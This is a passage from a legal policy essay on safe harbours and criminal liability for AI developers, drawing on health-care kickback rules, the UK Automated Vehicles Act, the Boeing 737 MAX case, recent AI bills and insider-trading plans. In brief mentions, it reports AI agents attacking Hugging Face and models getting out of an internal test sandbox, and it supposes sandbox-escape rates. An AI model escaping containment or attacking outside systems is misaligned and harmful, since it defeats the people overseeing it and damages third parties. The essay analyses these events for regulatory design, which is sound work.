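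The American Hospital Association had told the department that one of the proposed harbours was so prescriptive that it "would be of little use", according to RevCycleIntelligence's *AHA*. The department made changes before adopting the rules. In *Value Add or Valiant Effort*, Alarif and Maida (2023) reported that health-care organisations had taken advantage of many of the reforms, but thought the pandemic might have slowed their use of the new coordinated-care provisions. The association's complaint suggests another possible reason: the conditions were too hard to meet. This evidence is thin and doesn't show whether the new harbours reduced the law's chilling effect.

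### A prosecutor's promise

Prosecutors can also protect careful people without changing the law. In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA, the main federal hacking statute. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must try to avoid harming anyone and use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer. The policy does not protect someone who finds a flaw and then extorts money from the owner, even if they call it research.

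The policy has some force inside the department. Federal prosecutors must consult its computer crime section before bringing any CFAA charge. If the section advises against a charge, they must inform the Deputy Attorney General before bringing it, and sometimes need her approval.

A researcher can't enforce any of this in court. The Department of Justice included a typical disclaimer in a 2009 manual for its antitrust lawyers, stating that the guidance created no legal rights. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* notes that the 2022 policy has no effect on civil lawsuits. State prosecutors can also bring charges under their states' hacking laws. The general defence of official reliance might not help either, because a promise not to prosecute is not a statement that the conduct is legal.

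| | Listed harbour | Advisory opinion | 2022 charging policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone who meets every condition | Only the people who asked | Researchers whose good faith prosecutors accept |
| Whom it binds | Prosecutors and courts | The health department and the applicant | Federal prosecutors, but only internally |
| Time to introduce or obtain | 15 months from proposal to effect for the 2020 rules | 60 days after acceptance, plus delays | Effective on announcement |
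| How someone loses it | Missing one condition | Hiding or changing an important fact | Bad faith, or a new policy |

Prosecutors could introduce the policy quickly, without 15 months of rulemaking, but its application to AI is unclear. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with security researchers. She said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", such as studies of a model's unexpected behaviour that involve no ordinary security flaw. HackerOne therefore offers a voluntary scheme in which companies promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers and to support them if others do, though those promises can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found no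 safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in ten state bills on frontier AI.

The policy probably wouldn't have covered the attack on Hugging Face, even if prosecutors could have attributed the agents' conduct to OpenAI, because the agents weren't trying to make Hugging Face safer.

### What an AI regulator would need

The staff needn't be large. Suppose, with invented figures, that six frontier developers each request ten opinions a year, and each opinion takes a lawyer and two engineers four weeks. That is 720 weeks of work, or about 16 full-time employees, not counting the work of updating the list of harbours. Recruiting the engineers would be harder than funding their posts, because they would need to understand the newest models about as well as the developers do. Frontier developers can afford far more than $10,000 for an opinion, so fees could cover competitive salaries, as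 long as developers paid whether or not the answer was favourable.

The government is already building some of this expertise. In August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. Testers who see several companies' models could learn which containment methods fail and use that to write safe harbours. They would know less about models used only inside a company, unless developers had to share them.

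The biggest problem is delay. The inspector general proposed a further set of harbours in September 1993 and didn't finish it until November 1999. An AI list that took that long would describe models nobody used any more. Congress could let the regulator issue temporary harbours that take effect at once and expire after, say, a year unless the regulator renews them. Congress took a similar step in 1998, when it allowed the health department to put some kickback regulations into effect before public comments had arrived.

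The regulator could also save time by approving safeguards that change less often than models do. An opinion on whether a particular model is safe to release might be out of date within days. But a disconnected test laboratory, or a rule about who must approve any link to the internet, may stay much the same through fifty model updates. An opinion on either could last for months, as long as the developer had to ask again when a model gained an ability that might defeat the safeguard.

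Congress would also have to decide how much risk the regulator could approve. In advisory opinions, the inspector general aims to protect only arrangements with "little or no risk of fraud or abuse". That standard is sensible for kickbacks, but an AI regulator that used it would refuse to protect valuable models with small, well-understood dangers, where overdeterrence is most likely. When the department writes new harbours, Congress lets it consider benefits such as better care and easier access to treatment as well as the risk of fraud. An AI regulator would need the same power when it answers individual requests.

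## The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Britain has already passed a law, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, under which the government approves self-driving cars in advance. The Act makes it a crime for the company behind a car to mislead the government about the car's safety. But the company commits no offence under the Act merely because the car drove badly and crashed.

### How the government approves a car

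The transport secretary can authorise a car that passes the "self-driving test". The car's equipment must be able to drive it safely and legally without anyone watching the road, ready to step in. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules, so the car doesn't have to be perfect.

The transport secretary must first write a statement of safety principles, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. The principles must aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer overall. Each authorisation specifies where and in what conditions the car may drive itself, which might include motorways but not country lanes.

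Every authorised car must have a company, usually its manufacturer or software developer, responsible for making sure it keeps passing the test. If the car breaks a traffic rule, the transport secretary can suspend its authorisation, impose a financial penalty on the company, or order the company to fix the problem or compensate people. These sanctions are civil and don't require proof that anyone at the company was at fault.

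### Protection for the person in the driving seat

In the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the "user-in-charge" is the person in the driving seat while the car drives itself. Under section 47, she commits no offence "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven", so if the car speeds or hits a pedestrian, she isn't guilty of speeding or dangerous driving.

The protection ends if the car prompts her to take over and she does not do so within a set period. If she takes over and an accident follows from something the car had already done, she is still protected as long as she drives as well as a careful and competent driver would. She also remains responsible for matters other than driving, such as insurance and children's seat belts. If she relies on the immunity at a trial, she must prove that it applies, so she will probably need the car's data, which the company may hold.

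### The offences

Most of the criminal liability concerns safety information, which the Act defines as anything that would affect a reasonable observer's assessment of how safely the car is likely to travel. The court can sentence a person to prison, a fine or both, but it can only fine a company.

| Offence | Who can commit it | Defence the accused must prove | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
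| Giving the government false or misleading safety information, or withholding information it requires | The company, or an applicant for authorisation | Due diligence | 5 years |
| Destroying, hiding or altering required safety information to stop the government from getting it | Anyone | None, but prosecutors must prove the intention | 5 years |
| Failing to comply with an official demand for information or an interview | The company | Due diligence | 2 years |
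| Either of the first two offences, if somebody is then killed or seriously injured | Whoever committed the first offence | The offence no longer had a significant effect on the risk | 14 years |

To use the due diligence defence, the company must prove that it "took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence" to avoid committing the offence. The word "all" makes this demanding. A company that took nine sensible precautions and skipped a tenth could fail to establish the defence, whereas under the British fraud offence a jury might still find its procedures reasonable overall.

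Prosecutors don't have to prove that the company knew its information was false. For the aggravated offence, they must show that the correct information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and that an incident of that kind caused the death or injury.

The Act also lets the government require each company to name a person responsible for the information it provides. This nominated individual must agree to the role. If the company commits one of the basic information offences, she commits it too, unless she proves that she took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to prevent it. Other senior managers are guilty only if prosecutors prove that they consented to the offence or connived at it.

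It isn't clear whether the nominated individual could face 14 years in prison. The Act treats her as having committed the basic offence, and the aggravated offence applies to a "person" who has committed the basic one. But the government's *Explanatory Notes to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024* describe the aggravated offence, where the company gave false information or withheld information, as an offence of the company. A cautious engineer would want to know whether she could face that sentence before accepting the nomination.

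### Why the law punishes dishonesty instead of the crash

The offences come from the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022). The commissions wanted a "no-blame safety culture that learns from mistakes". If one car misjudges a junction, every car with the same software may do so too, so the company needs to report the problem quickly. A company that expects a prosecution after every crash has a reason to hide what went wrong. The commissions therefore thought a company shouldn't face prosecution simply because a human driver would.

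But a regulator can't judge a car's safety without honest information from the company, because the company knows far more about the car. The commissions gave three examples of conduct that should be criminal: misreporting test results, suppressing bad ones, and installing a device that makes the car behave differently during tests. They also warned that overly harsh penalties might encourage managers to cover up wrongdoing.

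The commissions argued for the aggravated offence partly to protect companies from a vaguer charge. After a death, the public would want a charge that mentioned the death, and prosecutors might turn to manslaughter, which the commissions called "general and uncertain". A structured offence would relieve that pressure. But prosecutors could still charge manslaughter, so a careful company still depends partly on their restraint.

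The Act also gives some protection to people who answer official questions. Prosecutors generally can't use a person's answers against them at a criminal trial unless the charge is one of the information offences. If an engineer admits to a bad design decision, for example, prosecutors can't use the admission to convict her of manslaughter. But if she admits to destroying test results, they can use the admission to convict her of destroying them.

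### What companies, insurers and safety groups said

Of the 73 people and organisations that answered the commissions' question about the new offences, 49 agreed with the proposals and one disagreed outright. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents hoped the offences would deter companies from compromising safety to gain a competitive advantage. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders (SMMT) accepted that some offences might be necessary but wanted to reserve them for "extreme behaviour only". Nobody supported these predictions about deterrence with measurements.

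The original plan would have made directors liable for neglect, which several developers thought would punish the wrong people. Five AI pointed out that a finance director may know nothing about safety, and Wayve said some of its most senior people were technical leads who managed nobody. The commissions responded by covering anyone with a significant role in managing safety, but limiting liability for carelessness to the nominated individual.

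The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham, a vehicle research centre, wanted junior employees who deliberately misled the regulator to face consequences too. The commissions replied that fraud law already covers employees who lie for gain. They didn't want to criminalise junior staff who stay silent, perhaps because they fear losing their jobs.

Five AI also argued that punishment should depend on the risk a company created, not on a single unlucky result. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, agreed that punishing results is irrational but thought it was part of people's natural moral sense. The Act partly satisfies both sides. A company commits the basic offence by submitting false information, even if nobody is hurt, whereas a reckless banker commits the section 36 offence only if the bank fails.

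The SMMT also wanted to copy a rule from medicines law that splits the burden of proof for due diligence, much as the judges in *Lambert* did for knowledge of the drugs. The commissions objected that prosecutors couldn't disprove the defence unless the company revealed what precautions it had taken. That objection is weak, because the medicines rule already requires the company to produce some evidence before prosecutors have to disprove the defence. A stronger objection is that a company might reveal only enough to create doubt.

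### A fault in fog

Suppose a company's engineers find that its car sometimes fails to notice cyclists in thick fog. The head of safety orders twenty more tests, but they take place in light mist, and the car passes them all. The company's safety case, the document that explains why the car is safe, states that the car drives well in poor visibility and omits the earlier failures. The nominated individual signs the safety case. The government authorises the car for all weathers, and it later kills a cyclist in fog.

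**The company** would probably be convicted. Its safety case was misleading about a fault that affects safety, and it would struggle to prove due diligence when its own engineers had seen the failures. The aggravated offence also fits, since the missing results would have shown the risk of this kind of crash. The company could plead that its omission no longer had a significant effect on the risk, for example because a software update had fixed the fault before the crash.

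The nominated individual must prove her own diligence. She should be acquitted if she asked for every failed test and the head of safety hid the fog test results from her, but probably won't be if she signed a summary without asking any questions. The court ignores the company's due diligence defence when it decides her case, so it could convict her even after acquitting the company.

**The head of safety** is harder to convict, although he is more to blame. Prosecutors must prove that he knew the safety case was misleading or deliberately avoided finding out. If the jury thinks he may honestly have believed that the tests in mist had settled the matter, it must acquit him. The Act is therefore harder on the person who signed than on the person who knew, unless the company gives both roles to the same person.

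A chief executive who never heard about the fault isn't guilty. The engineers commit no offence under the Act by staying silent, but they would if they deleted the results to deceive the government. The person in the driving seat is protected unless the car had signalled her to take over and her time to respond had run out.

Small changes to the facts give different results:

- If the company had reported the fog failures and the government had authorised the car anyway, nobody would have committed an information offence.
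- If the car had killed the cyclist in bright sunshine because of an unrelated fault, the company would be guilty of only the basic offence. The commissions used a similar example, in which a company hides poor results from tests at night and the car then kills someone during the day.
- If the engineers had found the fault after the authorisation, the company might not have had to report it at once. The commissions rejected a continuing duty to volunteer information, because it is hard to say when a suspicion becomes knowledge. They expected the regulator to ask regularly about new safety concerns instead. The Act does let the government require more by regulation.
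- If nobody had tested the car in fog, the company would have had no bad results to hide. But the government could refuse to authorise the car for fog until it saw some. Under a recklessness rule alone, a developer may gain by not testing, whereas here it loses permission to sell what it hasn't tested.

### What is in force in 2026

Nobody knows yet how well this works, because the part of the Act that contains the authorisation system and the information offences still wasn't in force at the end of May 2026. The government plans to introduce the full regulations in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

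A separate part of the Act, on permits for passenger services, took effect on 15 May 2026 along with its regulations. It allows trials of driverless taxis, but Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that no operator in London had completed the first stage of the process by early September. Uber and Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September under ordinary private hire licences instead. Each car has a licensed driver who must be ready to intervene and remains legally responsible for the whole journey.

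A driverless taxi service in London also needs Transport for London's consent. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee complains that Transport for London hasn't set a date for publishing guidance on how it will decide. The committee also doubts that safety results from American cities will hold on London's complicated roads. A regulator will need complete test results from British roads to settle that question, and the information offences are meant to secure them.

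### Could the same law work for general-purpose AI?

The approval test would be hard to copy. Even for cars, people disagreed about the benchmark. The commissions consulted on three, including "safer than the average human driver", and some respondents thought all of them were too low. But once Parliament has chosen a benchmark, a regulator can measure cars against it. To use invented figures, suppose careful drivers seriously injure someone once every 10 million miles. A fleet that drives 200 million miles would cause about 20 such injuries if it were equally safe, so 8 would be good evidence that it was safer.

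No careful and competent human does everything a general-purpose model does, and nobody can wait for 20 AI catastrophes to estimate how often they happen. The test would suit narrower products better. For instance, a regulator could compare a careful radiologist with a model that reads X-rays. It could also authorise a general-purpose model for some uses and not others, as it authorises cars for some roads and not others, but a developer can't easily stop customers from using a model for something else.

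The information offences would be much easier to borrow, because they don't depend on an agreed level of safety. A court has to decide only whether the missing information would have made a reasonable person think the product more dangerous. If a developer knew its sandbox had a hole and told a regulator it was sealed, a jury could convict the developer without deciding how secure a sandbox should be. A careful developer could also protect itself by reporting what it knew, without guessing whether a jury would approve of its decision to release the model.

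Testers may find thousands of ways to make a general-purpose model misbehave, and nearly all of them are relevant to safety. If a developer reported them all, the regulator could miss the important ones, but if it reported only those, it would risk prosecution for leaving something out. The commissions decided against making a badly organised safety case a crime, because a jury would be tempted to judge it in hindsight. They expected the regulator to send it back instead. An AI regulator would have to specify which results it wanted and in what form.

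The aggravated offence would also be less predictable. A crash in fog is clearly the kind of incident to expect from a vehicle that failed fog tests. But if a developer hides its model's ability to hack banks, and the model then shuts down a hospital's computers, lawyers could argue at length about whether the shutdown is the same kind of incident as hacking a bank. A statute could reduce this uncertainty by listing broad categories, such as hacking or help with biological weapons.

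The information offences also depend heavily on the regulator. If a developer discloses a danger and the regulator fails to understand it, as regulators have failed to understand dangers in aircraft, the developer has committed no offence and the model goes on sale.

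## The Boeing 737 MAX and approval before release

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. Both times a faulty sensor reading set off flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. Key officials who had approved the plane and its pilot training didn't know how powerful that software was.

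### What the FAA checked and what it missed

Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the MAX as a new version of the 737, which had been flying since the 1960s. It wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator sessions.

The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to lift the nose in some manoeuvres. Boeing's engineers added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose back down. MCAS took its readings from a single sensor. In the original design, it worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 the engineers extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

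The FAA did only a small part of the checking itself. American law lets it delegate the work to a manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing. A committee of the House of Representatives later found that 39% of the Boeing staff who did this work and answered a 2016 survey had reported possible undue pressure.

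A separate FAA group decided how much training pilots needed. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, was the company's contact with this group. He had told the group that MCAS worked only far outside normal flight, and the group had agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. In November 2016 he discovered in a simulator that MCAS now worked at low speeds. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". He didn't tell the group, and in January 2017 he asked the FAA to delete MCAS from its training report too. The FAA required only a short computer course.

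The inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change to MCAS, but that key certification engineers and the training officials said they did not. Boeing could therefore truthfully say that it had told "the FAA", although it hadn't told the officials who needed the information.

### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the training group. The department suspended the charge under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Less than a tenth of that was a criminal fine, and most of the rest was compensation for airlines.

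Forkner was the only individual prosecutors charged. The judge threw out two counts before trial, and in March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him of the other four, all of wire fraud, after deliberating for less than two hours. His lawyers argued that the engineers had never told him about the change, that his message was about a malfunctioning simulator, and that Boeing and the FAA were using him as a scapegoat. Boeing's admission that he had deceived the FAA didn't bind him or the jury.

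In January 2024, two days before Boeing's agreement expired, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. In May, the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024. He objected to a diversity provision in the choice of the company's monitor and to the court's small role in overseeing it.

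The Justice Department, by then under a new administration, agreed in May 2025 not to prosecute Boeing. Boeing promised more than $1.1 billion in penalties, compensation and safety spending. Judge O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, over the objections of many of the victims' relatives. He thought the agreement failed to secure the accountability that public safety required, but concluded that he had no power to refuse the dismissal.

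### Why prosecutors convicted no senior executive

The charge covered only what Boeing had told one group of officials about one system. To convict an executive, prosecutors would have had to prove that she knew the group had false information and meant to deceive it. Executives had pressed hard to avoid simulator training, but wanting to save money on training is not fraud. The 2021 agreement also made a conviction unlikely, because it stated that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct.

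Knowledge was also scattered, as in the invented case of the engineers and the sandbox. The engineers knew what MCAS could do but didn't handle pilot training, and Forkner, who did, learned about the change late. Courts haven't extended the *Park* doctrine to aircraft certification, so prosecutors couldn't rely on an executive's position alone. In 2022 Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, paid $1 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle a civil claim that he had misled investors about the plane's safety.

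The FAA's certificate gave Boeing permission to sell the plane, but no statute made that permission a legal defence. A legislature could plausibly pass one that does, and the MAX case shows which conditions it would need.

### Four conditions for an approval that protects

If regulatory approval were an unconditional defence, it would have protected Boeing from charges over the crashes because the company had successfully deceived the regulator. A company should lose protection if it left out a material fact, and the law should specify which officials must be told, so that a remark to a test pilot doesn't count as disclosure to the people who decide. The rule should be milder for individuals. An executive should keep her protection unless she knew of the omission or deliberately avoided learning about it. Otherwise she could lose it whenever a subordinate withheld a fact without her knowledge.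 This rule would still protect executives who simply didn't ask, but the law could narrow that gap by requiring a senior person to certify the application, as it does for advisory opinions on health-care payments.

The case also supports a **duty to update**. Forkner's first statements about MCAS may have been honest, but they became misleading when the engineers changed the software. A rule based only on what the company believed when it first spoke to the regulator would not have covered this. In December 2020 Congress required aircraft makers to disclose any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command, and to report later changes that would materially alter what they had submitted.

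**Expiry when the product changes.** An approval of software that moves the tail by 0.6 degrees shouldn't cover software that moves it by 2.5. This condition is harder to apply to AI models because they change so often, but the regulator could state the limits in advance. Suppose a model escapes from 2 of 100 test sandboxes, and the approval lasts until a version escapes from more than 5. An update that changes only the model's tone would keep the approval, but one that raises the number of escapes to 20 would end it.

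Disclosure can't replace the condition that **the regulator be able to judge for itself**. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA knew about MCAS. Its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash, in Ethiopia, came less than five months after the first. If Boeing had told the FAA everything it knew by then, a harbour based on disclosure alone would have protected it from criminal liability for that crash.

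A defendant can't reasonably be asked to prove that the regulator was competent, so the legislature has to address competence when it writes the law. It should let a regulator grant protection only for matters its own staff can test. For AI in 2026, that might include containment, but probably not the safety of a new model for every use.

### Does approval give certainty?

Approval can do more for a careful leader than any other safe harbour. In the earlier worked example, guidelines covered too little of her risk to change her decision. An approval that covered the whole release could reduce her chance of conviction to almost zero. She would also know this before the release, rather than having to wait for a jury to decide whether she had been careful enough.

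Approval before release takes time, and the MAX took about five years to certify. The certainty it gives also depends on what the developer disclosed in its application. A large developer has thousands of test results, and an honest one may overlook something that later looks important, so a rule that cancelled protection for any omission would give developers little reassurance. It would help to cancel protection only if the omitted facts would probably have changed the approval decision, though a jury would still have to judge that afterwards.

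The disclosure condition is much harder on a reckless leader than on a careful one. Suppose he gains 6 by skipping the safety work, loses 100 if convicted, and gets approval by hiding a bad test result. If there is a 20% chance of a disaster, and a 50% chance that investigators would then find the result and secure a conviction, his expected loss is 10. That is more than he gains, so he doesn't try it. If approval protected him whatever he had hidden, his expected loss would be close to zero. The 50% estimate may be too high, because prosecutors had Forkner's messages and he was still acquitted.

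### Does approval shift responsibility to a weaker party?

The FAA had roughly 45 people overseeing about 1,500 Boeing employees who did work it had delegated to the company. AI regulators may be weaker still, since developers know far more about their models than regulators do and can pay engineers far more. If approval is a complete defence, a company has less reason to worry about dangers that the regulator is unlikely to notice. It may also assign its best people to getting approval rather than to safety.

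Part of the reply is that someone outside the company must judge its decision anyway, and without approval before release, that falls to a jury with no technical training. But unlike a regulator deciding in advance, a jury judges after investigators have searched the company's files, and it doesn't need the company's cooperation next year.

Approval need not shift all the responsibility to the regulator. Congress could protect executives from prison for an approved risk but leave the company liable to pay victims, so that the company would still lose money from a danger the regulator missed. Congress could also make this protection depend on the company having no serious doubts of its own, so that the company would have to send an engineer's written warning to the regulator with its application. That would give the regulator some of the expertise it lacks.

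Checkers also help, if they are really independent. In September 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, and many other organisations urged Senate leaders to make audits mandatory and to let the government, not the companies, set the standards. The FAA's arrangement was nearly the opposite, because people paid by Boeing did the government's checking.

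### Approval of AI models so far

The American government already approves some AI releases informally. OpenAI first launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July 2026 that the administration had cleared a broad launch. One day later, models in OpenAI's internal hacking test got out of their sandbox. Permission to launch a product does not show whether a company runs its tests safely, so a safe harbour should treat the two separately.

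This informal approval isn't a safe harbour, because developers can't plan around conditions they can't read. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that, as of mid-October, the government hadn't published its framework and it was unclear which models the framework covered.

Licensing is an older idea. A 2023 proposal from the Office of Senator Blumenthal would have made licences depend on managing risk, testing before deployment and reporting harmful incidents, which is a partial duty to update. Two stronger proposals and a draft by Anthropic appeared in late 2026.

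| | Who checks the model | Who can stop it | What the developer has if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (a Senate bill) | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, by withholding approval | Permission to release |
| SAFE AI Act (a House discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary | A model that has met government standards |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | No official decision |

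### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to his news release (Targeted News Service). It would create a full licensing system in which an advanced model needs approval before release (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would have evaluators test models before companies deployed them, even internally.

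Neither proposal appears to protect anyone from prosecution. Hashim and colleagues mention no such protection in their comparison. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) mentions due process, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, but no immunity. Congress would have to grant immunity expressly, because a licence doesn't ordinarily excuse other crimes under American law. Approval under the MONITOR Act would be a defence to a charge of releasing a model without approval, but not by itself to a charge of hacking, manslaughter or lying to get the approval.

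Approval could still help a developer at trial. If prosecutors had to prove recklessness, she could argue that a risk the regulator had examined and accepted was justifiable. The defence of official reliance would probably help her less, because permission to release a model is not a ruling that everything the model later does is lawful.

The SAFE AI draft seems designed to keep responsibility with the developer. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and the descriptions of it include no exception for models that passed the government's tests. None of the main bills would override stronger state laws, so a federal immunity might not bind state prosecutors unless Congress said it did.

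An approval that applies only to release, as in the MONITOR Act, would come too late for an internal test like OpenAI's. The SAFE AI draft covers internal deployment, but the dangerous step in July was a test, so the draft's evaluators would have to check the sandbox before anyone, including themselves, tested the model.

### Anthropic's draft and the meaning of silence

In October 2026, Politico published a leaked draft bill by Anthropic. A model's developer could pay its evaluators, who would report serious dangers to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing an assessment, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The department could then ask a federal judge to block the model. The danger would have to involve at least $1 billion in damage or about 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a cyberattack, a biological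 weapon or a model evading control.

The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm caused by blocking the model. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports a critic's complaint that the draft doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of *not* blocking it. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), described the draft as a translation of the company's existing ideas that left out some of what it wanted. The company plans to revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

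If the department never goes to court, a developer may mistake its silence for approval. The department might have stayed silent because nobody told it about the danger, because the likely harm was only $900 million, because its evidence was too weak for a judge, or because it had too few lawyers. Its silence would be something like approval only if it had examined the model and found it safe, and the developer couldn't tell whether it had.

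Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of 100 new models are dangerous. The evaluators notice 6 of them, the department goes to court over 4, and the judge blocks 3. Of the 97 models that remain, 7 are dangerous. A model that the government didn't block therefore has about a 7% chance of being dangerous, down from 10%, and that reduction is far too small to justify immunity. Even a judge's refusal to block a model would show only that the department hadn't made its case, or that blocking the model would have done too much harm.

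The SAFE AI draft would create the same problem at first. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months, so until then a model might go unblocked even though no government evaluator had seen it.

A court could still hear evidence about the department's silence. A developer who had given the department every test result and heard nothing for six months would have a fair argument that she wasn't reckless. An evaluator's warning would count against her, because it would prove that she knew of the danger even if the department never acted on it. If Congress wanted to give developers firmer protection, it could let them ask the department for a written decision and provide that only such a decision, based on full disclosure of the facts, protects them.

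## Box-ticking: insider-trading plans and corporate compliance programmes

Box-ticking is hard to study because almost no one records the harm it fails to prevent. Share trading is an exception, where records show the date and price when an executive sells shares just before bad news. American executives have had a safe harbour for planned sales since 2000.

### Selling shares under a plan

Companies often pay senior executives in shares, and those executives nearly always know something the public doesn't, such as next quarter's profits. American law prohibits them from trading while they know important unpublished information about the company. An executive who wants to sell shares to buy a house may therefore never be able to sell them without legal risk.

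The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried to solve this problem with Rule 10b5-1, an affirmative defence for trades planned in advance. The SEC's *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures* (2022) sets out the original conditions. The executive had to show that:

- she adopted a written plan, or a similar contract or instruction, before she knew the inside information
- the plan fixed the amount, price and date of the trades, or gave a formula for them, or left her no further influence over them
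- the trade followed the plan
- she adopted the plan in good faith

If she met these conditions, she could sell shares even if she had since learned that the company was in trouble. By 2015, insiders at about half of S&P 500 companies used such plans.

The rule had no minimum waiting period, so an executive's plan could start trading on the day she adopted it. She could also cancel it at any time, even after learning a secret. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drug company's shares cost $100 before a trial result and will then move to $130 or $70 with equal probability. An executive who knows nothing about the result plans to sell just before the announcement, then learns the result early. If it is bad, she lets the sale go ahead at $100. If it is good, she cancels the sale and sells later at $130. She gets $115 a share on average, while a colleague who always follows the plan gets $100.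 If she intended this from the start, she lacked good faith, but nobody else could tell.

### Evidence that executives gamed the plans

Jagolinzer (2009), in *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade*, compared executives who used plans with colleagues who didn't. An early version of his study covered about 117,000 planned trades by 3,426 executives at 1,241 companies. Over the next six months, these legally protected trades beat the market by about 6%, compared with 1.9% for trades outside plans at the same companies. A sale beats the market if the shares then do worse than the market. He also found that executives tended to end their selling plans early when good news was coming.

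*Gaming the System* (Larcker, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) used better data on when executives adopted their plans. Executives had to report the date on a form for selling restricted shares, but 99% of these forms were filed on paper, and the SEC destroyed them after 90 days. The researchers bought scanned copies from January 2016 to May 2020, which covered 20,595 plans by 10,123 executives and sales worth $105 billion. They compared how each company's shares performed against others in its industry over the six months after the first planned sale, and identified three warning signs: a short wait between adopting the plan and the first sale, a plan with a single trade, and a sale before the company's next results.

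| Feature of the plan | Share of plans | Shares compared with their industry |
|---|---|---|
| First sale within 30 days of adoption | 14% | 2.5% worse |
| First sale after 30 to 60 days | About 25% | 1.5% worse |
| Only one trade | 49% | 4% worse if the wait was short, and somewhat worse even if it was long |
| First sale before that quarter's results | 38% | 2% to 3% worse |

Plans without these features didn't systematically avoid losses. Trades that began within 30 days were also about 50% larger than those that began after six months, as one would expect if some executives were hurrying to sell before bad news.

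These averages can't prove that any particular executive cheated, as Larcker and colleagues acknowledge. Because share prices move by far more than 2.5% for all sorts of reasons, many honest sellers would also have avoided a loss by luck.

In *When and How Are Rule 10b5-1 Plans Used for Insider Stock Sales?*, Fich, Parrino and Tran (2023) found that chief executives' sales under plans were generally less opportunistic than their sales outside them. But they also found that chief executives can get around the rule by influencing when the company reports profits, cancelling a plan selectively, or setting it to sell only above a certain price. Both findings could be true if most executives used the plans honestly while a minority used them as cover.

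### The 2022 repairs

The original rule already denied protection to anyone who had inside information when adopting a plan. However, the SEC recognised that outsiders could seldom tell whether an executive had met this condition. In December 2022 it added conditions that are easier to check:

- Directors and officers must wait at least 90 days before the first trade, and until two business days after the company files its results for the quarter in which they adopted the plan. The wait can't exceed 120 days.
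- They must certify that they have no inside information and are adopting the plan in good faith.
- They must act in good faith for as long as the plan lasts, not just on the day they adopt it.
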